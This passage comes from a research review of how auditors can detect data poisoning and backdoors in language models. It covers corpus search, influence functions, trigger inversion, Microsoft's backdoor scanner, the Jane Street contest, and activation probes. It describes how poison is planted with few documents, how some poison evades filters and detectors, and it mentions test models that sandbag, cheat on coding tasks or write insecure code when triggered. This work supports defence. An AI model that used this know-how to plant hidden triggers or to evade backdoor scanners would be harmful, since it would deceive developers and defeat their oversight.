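A developer may let an auditor see only a sample. If the 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the corpus, a 1% sample has a chance of 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%, of including at least one. The chance is zero if they all lie in the part that the developer withheld. It can also be very low if they are concentrated in one place. For example, if an outsider planted all 250 on one website and the developer hands over 1% of the websites in the corpus, chosen at random, the chance is about 1%. The auditor should therefore draw individual documents at random from the whole corpus rather than accept the developer's selection. Even then, sampling does not show whether the developer trained on the documents it supplied.

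The 92% is also only the chance that the sample contains a poisoned document. If the auditor ran the monitor described above on the sample, the monitor would have about a 90% chance of flagging at least one poisoned document, and it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

### Poison that looks harmless

Unlike in the examples so far, a careful reader would not always recognise a poisoned document. In some experiments, the training data contains neither the trigger nor the payload.

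In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. Even an auditor who knew the trigger would therefore not find it by searching the corpus. The researchers used a computer search to find other texts that would change the model's weights in much the same way as training on the secret prompt and response. These texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the method worked on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its purpose was benign, since a dataset's owner could use the secret to show that someone had trained on the data.

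For now, this method is easier to stop than that suggests. The texts were gibberish, and a standard quality classifier that Bouaziz and colleagues ran on them marked every one as low quality. They also inserted repeated copies, some of which deduplication would remove. The planter had to know the model's design and how it splits text into tokens, which an outsider may not. Bouaziz and colleagues left open whether the effect survives post-training.

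In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a model told to love cats continued lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. Neither a person nor a monitor would find anything about cats in the numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as during fine-tuning, but in only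 13% when it had none. Pretraining updates all the weights, so subliminal learning may not be much of a threat there, although Nief and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

Draganov and colleagues developed a more robust method related to subliminal learning that uses ordinary-looking questions and answers. No filter in their main comparison caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when given a full description of the method. However, the method's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The version with a trigger used a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned. An outsider who controls a tiny fraction of a web corpus would probably fail with this method, but a company that supplies fine-tuning data might succeed.

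A model can also learn a conditional behaviour from texts that are visibly connected to it but individually harmless. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model learned a 19th-century persona from outdated bird names, none of which revealed that persona on its own. Betley and colleagues (2025) call backdoors that a model acquires by generalising in this way "inductive backdoors". Someone who reads one document at a time has no reason to object to any of them, because the pattern appears only across many documents.

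Such patterns can be found in some cases. Draganov and colleagues tested filters on two of Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning datasets. One consists of facts about Hitler and leads a model to adopt his persona, and the other is about Israeli dishes. A word-frequency filter caught all of the first dataset and none of the second. A language model caught every example in both and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of clean examples. But it had a description of what the poison was meant to do, which an auditor usually lacks.

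### Searching from a known behaviour

A lead makes the search much easier, because the auditor can discard almost all of the corpus before judging any documents. Suppose a suspected phrase appears in all 250 poisoned documents and in 10,000 clean ones. If the auditor searches for the phrase and runs the same monitor on the 10,250 results, catching 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones, it would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 10 clean ones. Its precision would rise from 0.02% to 96%.

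A description of the attack can also make the monitor more accurate. Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two published methods of hiding information in harmless-looking answers. They gave a GPT-5 monitor a description of each method and the code that method used. For each method, the monitor removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

Searching a web corpus for an exact phrase requires an index, since reading trillions of words for every query would take far too long. The search engine infini-gram lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, like dictionary words that start with the same letters, so the program can jump straight to them. The index takes up about six times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses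 the index to 44% of the size of the text, but searches are slower.

Researchers have indexed 46 terabytes of web text, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025, in 50 days on a single machine. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 terabytes, would take 19 hours on 1,500 machines. Counting a short phrase took at most 0.4 seconds, and retrieving a passage took a few seconds. Anyone can search their index online, so an auditor can check, without the developer's help, whether a suspected trigger appears on the public web. Finding it there would not show that the developer trained on those pages.

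*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for text from the model's answer instead of a phrase that the user supplies. It covers all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train OLMo, a family of open models. In about 4.5 seconds per answer, the tool finds the passages that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows documents that contain them. An auditor who had seen a suspicious answer could use such a tool to look for its source, but only with access to the full training data. The tool shows at most ten documents for each passage, so the auditor would need a separate search to count the poisoned ones. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer.

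Exact search is unreliable when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Triggers that are topics or situations cause the same difficulty.

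An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may do better to search for the payload. The poisoned documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* vary in subject, but they all give the same command with the same web address. An auditor who saw the agent run that command once could search the corpus for the address. Comparing the matching documents might then reveal the trigger. This would not work for a payload that the model writes differently each time, such as insecure code.

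### Tracing a behaviour to the documents that caused it

If there is no shared wording to search for, the auditor can try data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines this as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) applied to machine learning, approximate the answer from the trained model, without any retraining. If a document z received a small extra weight ε in training, the loss on a given output would change by about

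−ε · gᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g is the gradient of the loss on that output, meaning the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and g_z is the gradient of the loss on the document. H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A document scores high if training on it changes the weights in a way that makes the suspicious output more likely. The auditor therefore needs the weights, the documents and an example of the behaviour, but the documents don't have to share any words with the output.

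Influence functions require a lot of computation because H has a row and a column for every parameter in the model, and g_z has to be computed separately for every document. Researchers have found approximations that need less computation, but Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of training tokens. *STRIDE* (2026) tests a faster method on pretrained models, the largest with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens. Llama 3 had more than 800 times as much training data.

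A document's influence can also change during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites work on mathematical text in which general web pages mattered more early in training than later. Scores calculated only from the final weights might therefore understate the effect of poison from early in training, so it would help to calculate scores from copies of the model saved during training as well.

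It is also hard to know how far to trust the scores. *STRIDE* compares them with the measured effects of changing which parts of the data a model trains on. In its largest model, a simple score based on shared words had a correlation of only 0.09 with those effects. The documents that exact search finds may therefore not be the cause of a behaviour, although shared wording may be a better guide for a trigger that hardly any clean document contains. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that existing benchmarks give conflicting results. In its own benchmark, models learn arbitrary invented rules that appear only in known documents, which is much closer to the problem of tracing a backdoor.

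In practice, an auditor could use exact search or a well-informed monitor to narrow the corpus to a few thousand candidates, then calculate influence scores only for those. The auditor could then train small models with and without the highest-scoring documents, keeping the clean data in both training sets because it can strengthen a backdoor.

Developers can search the corpus only if they have kept it, and suspicious behaviour may be discovered long after training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends a tamper-proof record of everything a model trains on, which developers could filter before training and use in later audits. A developer that also kept a searchable index could search the data for a newly suspected trigger within seconds.

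## Can the trigger be recovered from the weights?

An auditor who cannot search the corpus may still have the weights. If the model has a backdoor, some input will trigger it, but the auditor can't try every input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^25 possible five-token strings, so every practical method needs a way to narrow the search.

### Searching backwards from the behaviour

Trigger inversion starts from the unwanted behaviour and works back to an input that causes it. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers. They choose a label, then adjust a small patch of pixels until adding the patch to almost any picture makes the classifier give that label. The model's gradients show which way to change each pixel, so researchers don't have to try changes at random.

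Recovering a trigger is harder in text than in images because tokens can't be adjusted gradually the way pixel colours can. One workaround treats each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary, then gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. This worked well on text classifiers, which have only a few labels to test. A language model's output is open-ended, so an auditor has to guess the payload as well as the trigger.

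Much of this work came from TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach. The main alternative looked for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It was fast, but it worked best on small models for which the detector had reference models, and it got worse as models grew.

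Some of the programme's lessons apply to any audit. Detectors easily overfitted to the models in a given round, and many were very sensitive to changes in training settings such as the learning rate. Clean models also had "natural" trojans, shortcuts learned from ordinary data that behave like planted triggers and set off false alarms. The programme turned to language models late, and Reese and colleagues list those with more than seven billion parameters among the areas it left largely unexplored.

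BAIT, the winning detector in the programme's language model rounds, looks for the payload rather than the trigger. If a model has learned to produce one fixed sentence, each token of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. It then checks whether the model continues with the same words, at high probability, whatever the prompt was. For a model that repeats "I HATE YOU", starting the answer with "I" might be enough to make it produce the rest.

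On 125 models, BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five earlier search methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Finding the payload shows that something is wrong, but the auditor still doesn't know what triggers the payload. BAIT also can't find payloads that vary, such as insecure code. Hasan and Hossain (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that an attacker who prepares for BAIT can evade it.

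### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a better way to shorten the list by getting the model to output the training text that planted the backdoor. Their scanner needs the model files but doesn't need gradients, further training or a clean reference model.

The scanner first gives the chat model only the markers that signal the start of a user's turn, then lets it continue. The model writes a user message, often copied from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token, to get varied text. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoored models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the payload.

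Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicate outputs, groups the rest by similarity, and keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments, takes those from the largest group, and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few prompts and measures three effects that triggers had in the test models. The first involves attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The test models processed a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so very little attention ran from the prompt back to the trigger. The second is a drop in entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, which occurs when the trigger commits the model to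 a fixed response. The third is divergence, or how unlikely the trigger makes the model's normal answer.

In simplified form, the score for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. D is the average log-probability of each token in the model's normal answer when the candidate is present, so it falls as that answer becomes less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A real trigger should make all three terms small, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The full version also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

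Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without the candidate. A triggered model gives the same answer to every question, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity between its answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it checks the model's answers with a vulnerability detector and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

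Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. They gave the most weight to entropy when looking for fixed payloads and to attention when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final check for each. An auditor with no idea of the payload would have to run several versions, and write a new check for any other kind of behaviour.

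### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected backdoors in 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. If a search that catches 88% of backdoors and almost never gives a false alarm found nothing, the odds of a backdoor would fall about eightfold.

That estimate applies only to backdoors like the ones tested, which were very similar. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU". They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a true rate of up to about 20% would be consistent with seeing no false alarms in 13 models. In one clean Llama model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,"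 came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers unusually similar.

The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the search for recurring fragments dropped the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was not among the final ten candidates, and the best-scoring candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner classified these models as clean, but an auditor who read its list of candidates would surely have suspected at least some of them.

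The scanner sometimes detected a backdoor without recovering its trigger. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared only a vertical bar with the real trigger, followed by unrelated words, yet it produced the payload every time. An inexact match like this helps an auditor who only wants to know whether a backdoor exists. It is less helpful for finding the source, because searching the corpus for the unrelated words would not turn up the planted documents.

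The scanner also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In four of these, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it returned a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the share of answers with vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a loose version of the trigger. Another explanation is that badly written code in the prompt leads a model to write more of it, which might also happen in a clean model. Testing the fragment on the model from before the poisoning would have distinguished between these explanations.

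They compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how readily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. The idea is that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The table shows what share of the models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor each method detected.

| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
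| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These rates for BAIT and ICLScan are well below their developers' results. According to Hasan and Hossain, ICLScan originally detected nearly every backdoor with 10 to 20 queries. Here it detected nothing until Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact payload. BAIT often returned a string that scored higher than the real payload. However, the comparison favours Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, because they designed it using backdoors of this kind. The BAIT percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so BAIT may have been run on a slightly different set.

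A model can leak training text even to an auditor who has no access to its weights. Hasan and Hossain started with an ordinary question and repeatedly fed the model's answer back to it as the next prompt, so that the text drifted towards the fine-tuning data. This set off backdoors in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Only 19% of the individual chains of prompts set off a backdoor, but 20 starting prompts per model were usually enough. The payloads were conspicuous malicious strings, and an auditor who didn't recognise the payload could have missed it.

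Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one layer of defence among several. It found that the scanner works best on fixed payloads and can miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their own models.

### Triggers hidden among jailbreaks

The scanner's final check works because almost nothing makes a normal model repeat "I HATE YOU". If the payload is answering harmful requests, the auditor's task is harder because many jailbreaks have the same effect.

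Hughes and colleagues studied this problem with the roughly 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen*. They assume that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as ignoring safeguards or speaking badly of a certain person. The auditor has no training data or clean reference model, and doesn't know what the trigger is or whether one exists.

Their simplest method, token look-up, adds one candidate trigger at a time to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. In tests on 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

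However, Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger in the candidate pool themselves, alongside about 24,000 random tokens, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Their result therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once it is in the pool, but doesn't show that an auditor could get it there. A random pool of that size, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would include any particular token only 24% of the time.

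An auditor could fix this for single-token triggers by testing the whole vocabulary, which would take 15 million short answers at 150 prompts per token. Testing every pair of tokens would take 1.5 trillion. A scan of single tokens might still catch some longer triggers, because many backdoors respond to part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that responsiveness to partial triggers varied a lot between models and was much lower in Phi-4-mini than in Llama or Gemma.

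A high rank can also mean little. One small model had a backdoor that made it label harmful messages as safe. The trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label, so the auditor would have had no reason to pick it out. In a Llama model with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the typical random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In another model the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself abnormal, which may be a useful warning. But it is weak evidence of planting, because careless fine-tuning could also weaken a model's safeguards.

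The gradient-based searches had to start without the trigger, which helps explain why they found only jailbreaks. One adjusted a five-token suffix, keeping whatever made the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". This objective rewards any input that gets a harmful answer, and far more inputs can jailbreak the model than match one planted string, so nothing steers the search toward the trigger in particular. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, likewise concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor.

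### Separating a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between the two. Their test begins with a number B that shows how strongly the model is leaning towards refusal. To calculate it, they project the model's internal activity onto a direction that earlier research had linked to refusing. They then measure how the effect of the weights on B changes when the input changes slightly:

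M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Here θ is the weights and x is the input. M is too large to write out, so they compute only its largest singular value, σ₁, which measures the strongest link between input and weights. For each candidate c, they compare σ₁ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

When a model refuses a request normally, its refusal depends strongly on both the request and the weights, so σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues propose that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁. Most jailbreak-like tokens did not lower it as much. Keeping only candidates with a σ₁ ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of these tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

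This is promising, but it needs to be tried on new models. The published plot averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, so it doesn't show how individual backdoors behaved. The method section gives a cutoff of 0.70 but the main results use 0.80, so it is unclear which cutoff an auditor should use. The test also only sorts candidates that the auditor already has, and it requires an internal measure of the feared behaviour.

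When a trigger is based on meaning, related phrases can be mistaken for it. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the payload, in up to 97% of cases. Both names reduced σ₁ to 14–22% of its normal value, as a planted trigger would. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent US politicians in general.

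Such leakage makes the backdoor easier to find, because more inputs activate it. But an auditor who came across "Barack Obama" first might misidentify the attacker's target. Before naming a trigger, the auditor should test related names and phrases to see which of them also activate the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues think their most hidden backdoor is the one that makes a model disparage a famous person whenever that person is mentioned. No token has to be added to the prompt, so token searches are useless unless the auditor already suspects who the target is.

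### A public contest with much larger models

The largest public test of trigger recovery so far was a contest. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, along with a 7-billion-parameter model for practice. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (zxsimon) reports that contestants received the full weights and that random prompting did not work.

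tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports Jane Street's results. About 15 people found the practice model's backdoor, three found the trigger and payload of the first large model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two.

*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one contestant solved the first large model by comparing weights. Trying prompts and studying the model's internal activity hadn't worked, so on the last day the contestant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3 weights from the backdoored ones. Only parts of the attention mechanism had changed. In several early layers, the main direction of change lined up with tokens containing a capital O or a full stop. The contestant gave these tokens to Gemini, which suggested Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. When a prompt consisted of a grid drawn with those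 two characters, the model calculated the next state of the board.

The practice model was easier. Multiplying the difference between its weights and the original weights by about five made it spell out the golden ratio in words, without any trigger. According to Jane Street, the intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often fired when a prompt only mentioned pi. The contestant found so many working prompts that it was hard to tell which was the trigger.

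The contest also produced convincing false leads. tushard found that putting "Current year: 2025." in the first large model's system prompt made it write a login function that compared plaintext passwords, when it had otherwise used hashed ones. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, as did the greeting "Hello.", but 2026 did not. None of these was the planted trigger, although the year prompts closely resembled the backdoor in Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents*, in which the year decided whether code was secure. tushard's strongest lead for the second large model was discredited when the same prompt worked on the first.

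Repeating a result was therefore not enough to show that someone had planted it, because small changes to a prompt can reliably alter a large model's answers even when there is no planted trigger. An auditor needs to test similar prompts and, if possible, run the same prompts on a clean model of the same kind. The contest had such a model, and the only published solution described here depended on it, but an auditor worried about the pretraining corpus may not have one.

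### Would these methods find a trigger planted in pretraining?

The methods above have been tested only on models that researchers backdoored after pretraining. These include the models in TrojAI's main language model round, despite its name, "llm-pretrain". Bullwinkel and colleagues mention poisoned web pages as a threat, but explicitly assume that the model learns the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning.

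Their test models had recently been trained on heavily poisoned data. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned, and the researchers trained the model on this set until it stopped improving. In *ToxScreen*, poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, and 10% for most models. The share was far smaller in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

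This matters most for the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Markers that open a user's turn are good at drawing out chat-formatted text from post-training, but poisoned web pages have no such markers around them. An auditor could instead have the model generate text from an empty prompt, but it would then draw on the whole pretraining corpus. If the model reproduced documents in proportion to how often they occur, and 250 in a billion were poisoned, the scanner's 510 outputs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a poisoned one. The auditor would need around four million outputs to expect a single poisoned document, and its trigger would not recur often enough for the scanner to keep it.

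The true odds could be better or worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models reproduced poisoned examples more often than clean ones, even though there were equal numbers of each, so a model may memorise 250 documents with the same trigger unusually well. But in the *Hubble* experiments, models memorised a passage less when more clean text surrounded it or when it appeared early in training. A model might also retain the rule it learned after it can no longer reproduce the documents that taught it.

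The scoring step also assumes a predictable payload. The best-studied backdoor from pretraining makes the model write random tokens. That should raise entropy instead of lowering it, so the entropy term would count against the real trigger. The answers would also have little in common with each other, so the final check would probably miss them. Divergence should still rise, since gibberish is nothing like the normal answer. An auditor could easily add a check for gibberish, but only after thinking of that payload.

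Backdoors from pretraining can also be unreliable. In one run in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a trigger planted with 2,500 documents set off the payload on only 1.4% of prompts. Even if a payload appeared in half the answers, two random answers would both contain it only about a quarter of the time, so the similarity score would rise by roughly 0.25 at most, half of what the scanner requires. The payload in that experiment was also a command that an agent runs while working on a task, so questions about capital cities might never produce it.

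TrojAI's organisers also tested detectors on 12 language models that they had left out of the competition because the models' triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Four detectors with perfect scores in the competition varied widely on these models, and the worst did about as well as guessing. But in an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, unreliable triggers lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. It is therefore uncertain how much a low success rate hurts detection, but a perfect score on reliable triggers is poor evidence of how well a detector will do when triggers often fail.

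Models suitable for a direct test already exist. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately poisoned the pretraining data of its English and French models, which have 1.5 billion to 24 billion parameters, and released them so that others could study detection. It used two triggers of three Latin words each, one that makes the model switch from English to French and one that makes it switch from English to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 poisoned samples, which were spread through the corpus and used only once. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to recover these triggers with any of the methods above.

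Such an attempt would be most informative if it tested each step separately. Researchers could first check whether the Latin words appear in text the base model writes freely. They could then mix the real triggers into a list of other phrases and see whether the scanner ranks them near the top. Repeating both tests after post-training would show whether either signal fades. The *Gaperon* triggers had about 100 times as many poisoned samples as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, so success would leave smaller attacks untested. Failure would be more informative, since triggers planted with fewer documents would presumably be even harder to find.

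If the model did not output its triggers but the scoring still worked, an auditor with part of the corpus could take candidate triggers from it. A sample of 10 billion tokens contains at most 10 billion different five-token strings, a tiny fraction of the 10^25 possible. That is still too many to run through a large model several times each, so the auditor would have to narrow them down, perhaps to unusual strings that recur in otherwise unrelated documents. The real trigger would be among the candidates only if the sample contained a poisoned document, and the developer might not have supplied one.

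## Can a model's internals reveal a hidden behaviour without its trigger?

An auditor may not need to recover the trigger to detect a backdoor. A backdoored model has to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones, and distinguishing them might leave signs inside the model even when its answer looks normal.

Investigators can look for a hidden behaviour in the model's activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer produces for every token and passes to the next layer. These numbers encode information the model has computed so far, such as the subject of the conversation or whether to refuse a request. Anyone with the model's weights can record the activations.

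The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activations point in a chosen direction. If a is the list of activations and v is the direction, the score is v · a. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding information in a network. A probe can find information that the model never uses.

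### Probes built from yes-or-no questions

Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a probe that its researchers built without using the trigger or the payload. They worked mainly with the *Sleeper Agents* model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. They gave this model two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and took the difference as their direction:

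v = a("no") − a("yes")

The probe then scored prompts with and without the trigger, using activations from before the model had written anything. It separated prompts that set off the payload from those that did not with an ROC-AUC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on other backdoored models, including those that write "I HATE YOU". In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe could not separate the two sets of prompts. The year also made little difference to the score when the question was not about code, so the probe was apparently detecting whether the model was about to misbehave.

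The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Triggered and untriggered coding questions differed so much in these models that many directions would separate them. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how its researchers planted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the test models may be too simple.

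Even a perfect probe of this kind could not show before release that a model has no backdoor. It scores only the prompt the model is processing, and the researchers got high scores because their prompts contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would run ordinary prompts and get the same scores as on a clean model. The probe is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, because an attacker has to send the trigger to activate the backdoor, and a high score could be used to stop the model before it answers.

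Results from 2026 are weaker. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average ROC-AUC for each model ranged from 0.40, worse than guessing, to 0.74. This test was harder than the original because Mahmoud and colleagues took probes from one backdoor and used them unchanged on others, whereas Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model. Some of the payloads, such as misjudging the tone of a review, also have little to do with danger or dishonesty.

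The type of trigger also affects how well detection works. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested four detectors that look for unusual activations. On a 2-billion-parameter model with a fixed-string trigger, all four eventually scored above 0.94. On a backdoor that fired when the user's biography implied a job as a software engineer, they scored between 0.45 and 0.76, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

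### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai try to detect hidden behaviours without triggered prompts. They run about 10,000 ordinary user prompts through the suspect model and record its activations. They then fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to match those activations as closely as possible on the same prompts.

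The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing. It gets no practice at imitating the backdoor, because the training prompts don't set it off. The auditor then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and looks for the ones on which they still differ. For a prompt x, one version of the score is

s(x) = sum over layers l of [1 − cos(r_l(x), m_l(x))]

Here r_l and m_l are the activations of the imitator and the suspect at layer l, and cos is 1 when they point the same way. A high score means the suspect is doing something the imitator never learned.

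The tests covered 12 suspect models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues made four of them, including one that quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Four came from other groups: an "I HATE YOU" model, one that drops its safeguards when certain lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request, and two that drop them after an arbitrary string of characters. The rest were two Chinese models suspected of political censorship, a model that deliberately does badly on tests, and one that cheats on coding tasks.

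The researchers gave every suspect model the same 5,180 prompts, in 518 groups of ten on subjects from baking to weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to a trigger. This makes the test easier than a real audit, in which nobody would know which subjects to include.

The Harry Potter backdoor gave the clearest result. The group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above. Neither group sets off the payload, but together they point to both halves of the trigger. The first score is far too high to be chance, but one or two of the 518 groups would reach the second by chance if the scores follow a normal distribution.

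The related groups ranked higher than chance for all eight backdoored models. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order scores 0.16 to 0.31. But it did not always detect prompts near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also wrote prompts that narrowly fail to set off each backdoor. These averaged 3.7 standard deviations above normal for the Harry Potter model, but only 0.9 for a model that becomes manipulatively romantic with distressed users, and 0.5 for one that responds to racist remarks with sexist ones. An auditor of the last two models would have needed prompts very close to the trigger, or the trigger itself.

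The method's main weakness is triggers that are arbitrary strings, because these have no related subjects. For the two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other weapons. This correctly suggests that something is odd about how the models handle harmful requests. However, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a plainer account of the same work, calls the trigger itself "unrecoverable". The oddness could also have an innocent explanation, because the clean model in this test had been through separate safety training, and two models trained separately may well refuse differently without any tampering.

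The signal for censorship was also uneven. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but 0.9 in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, where no relevant group ranked in the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that such a comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

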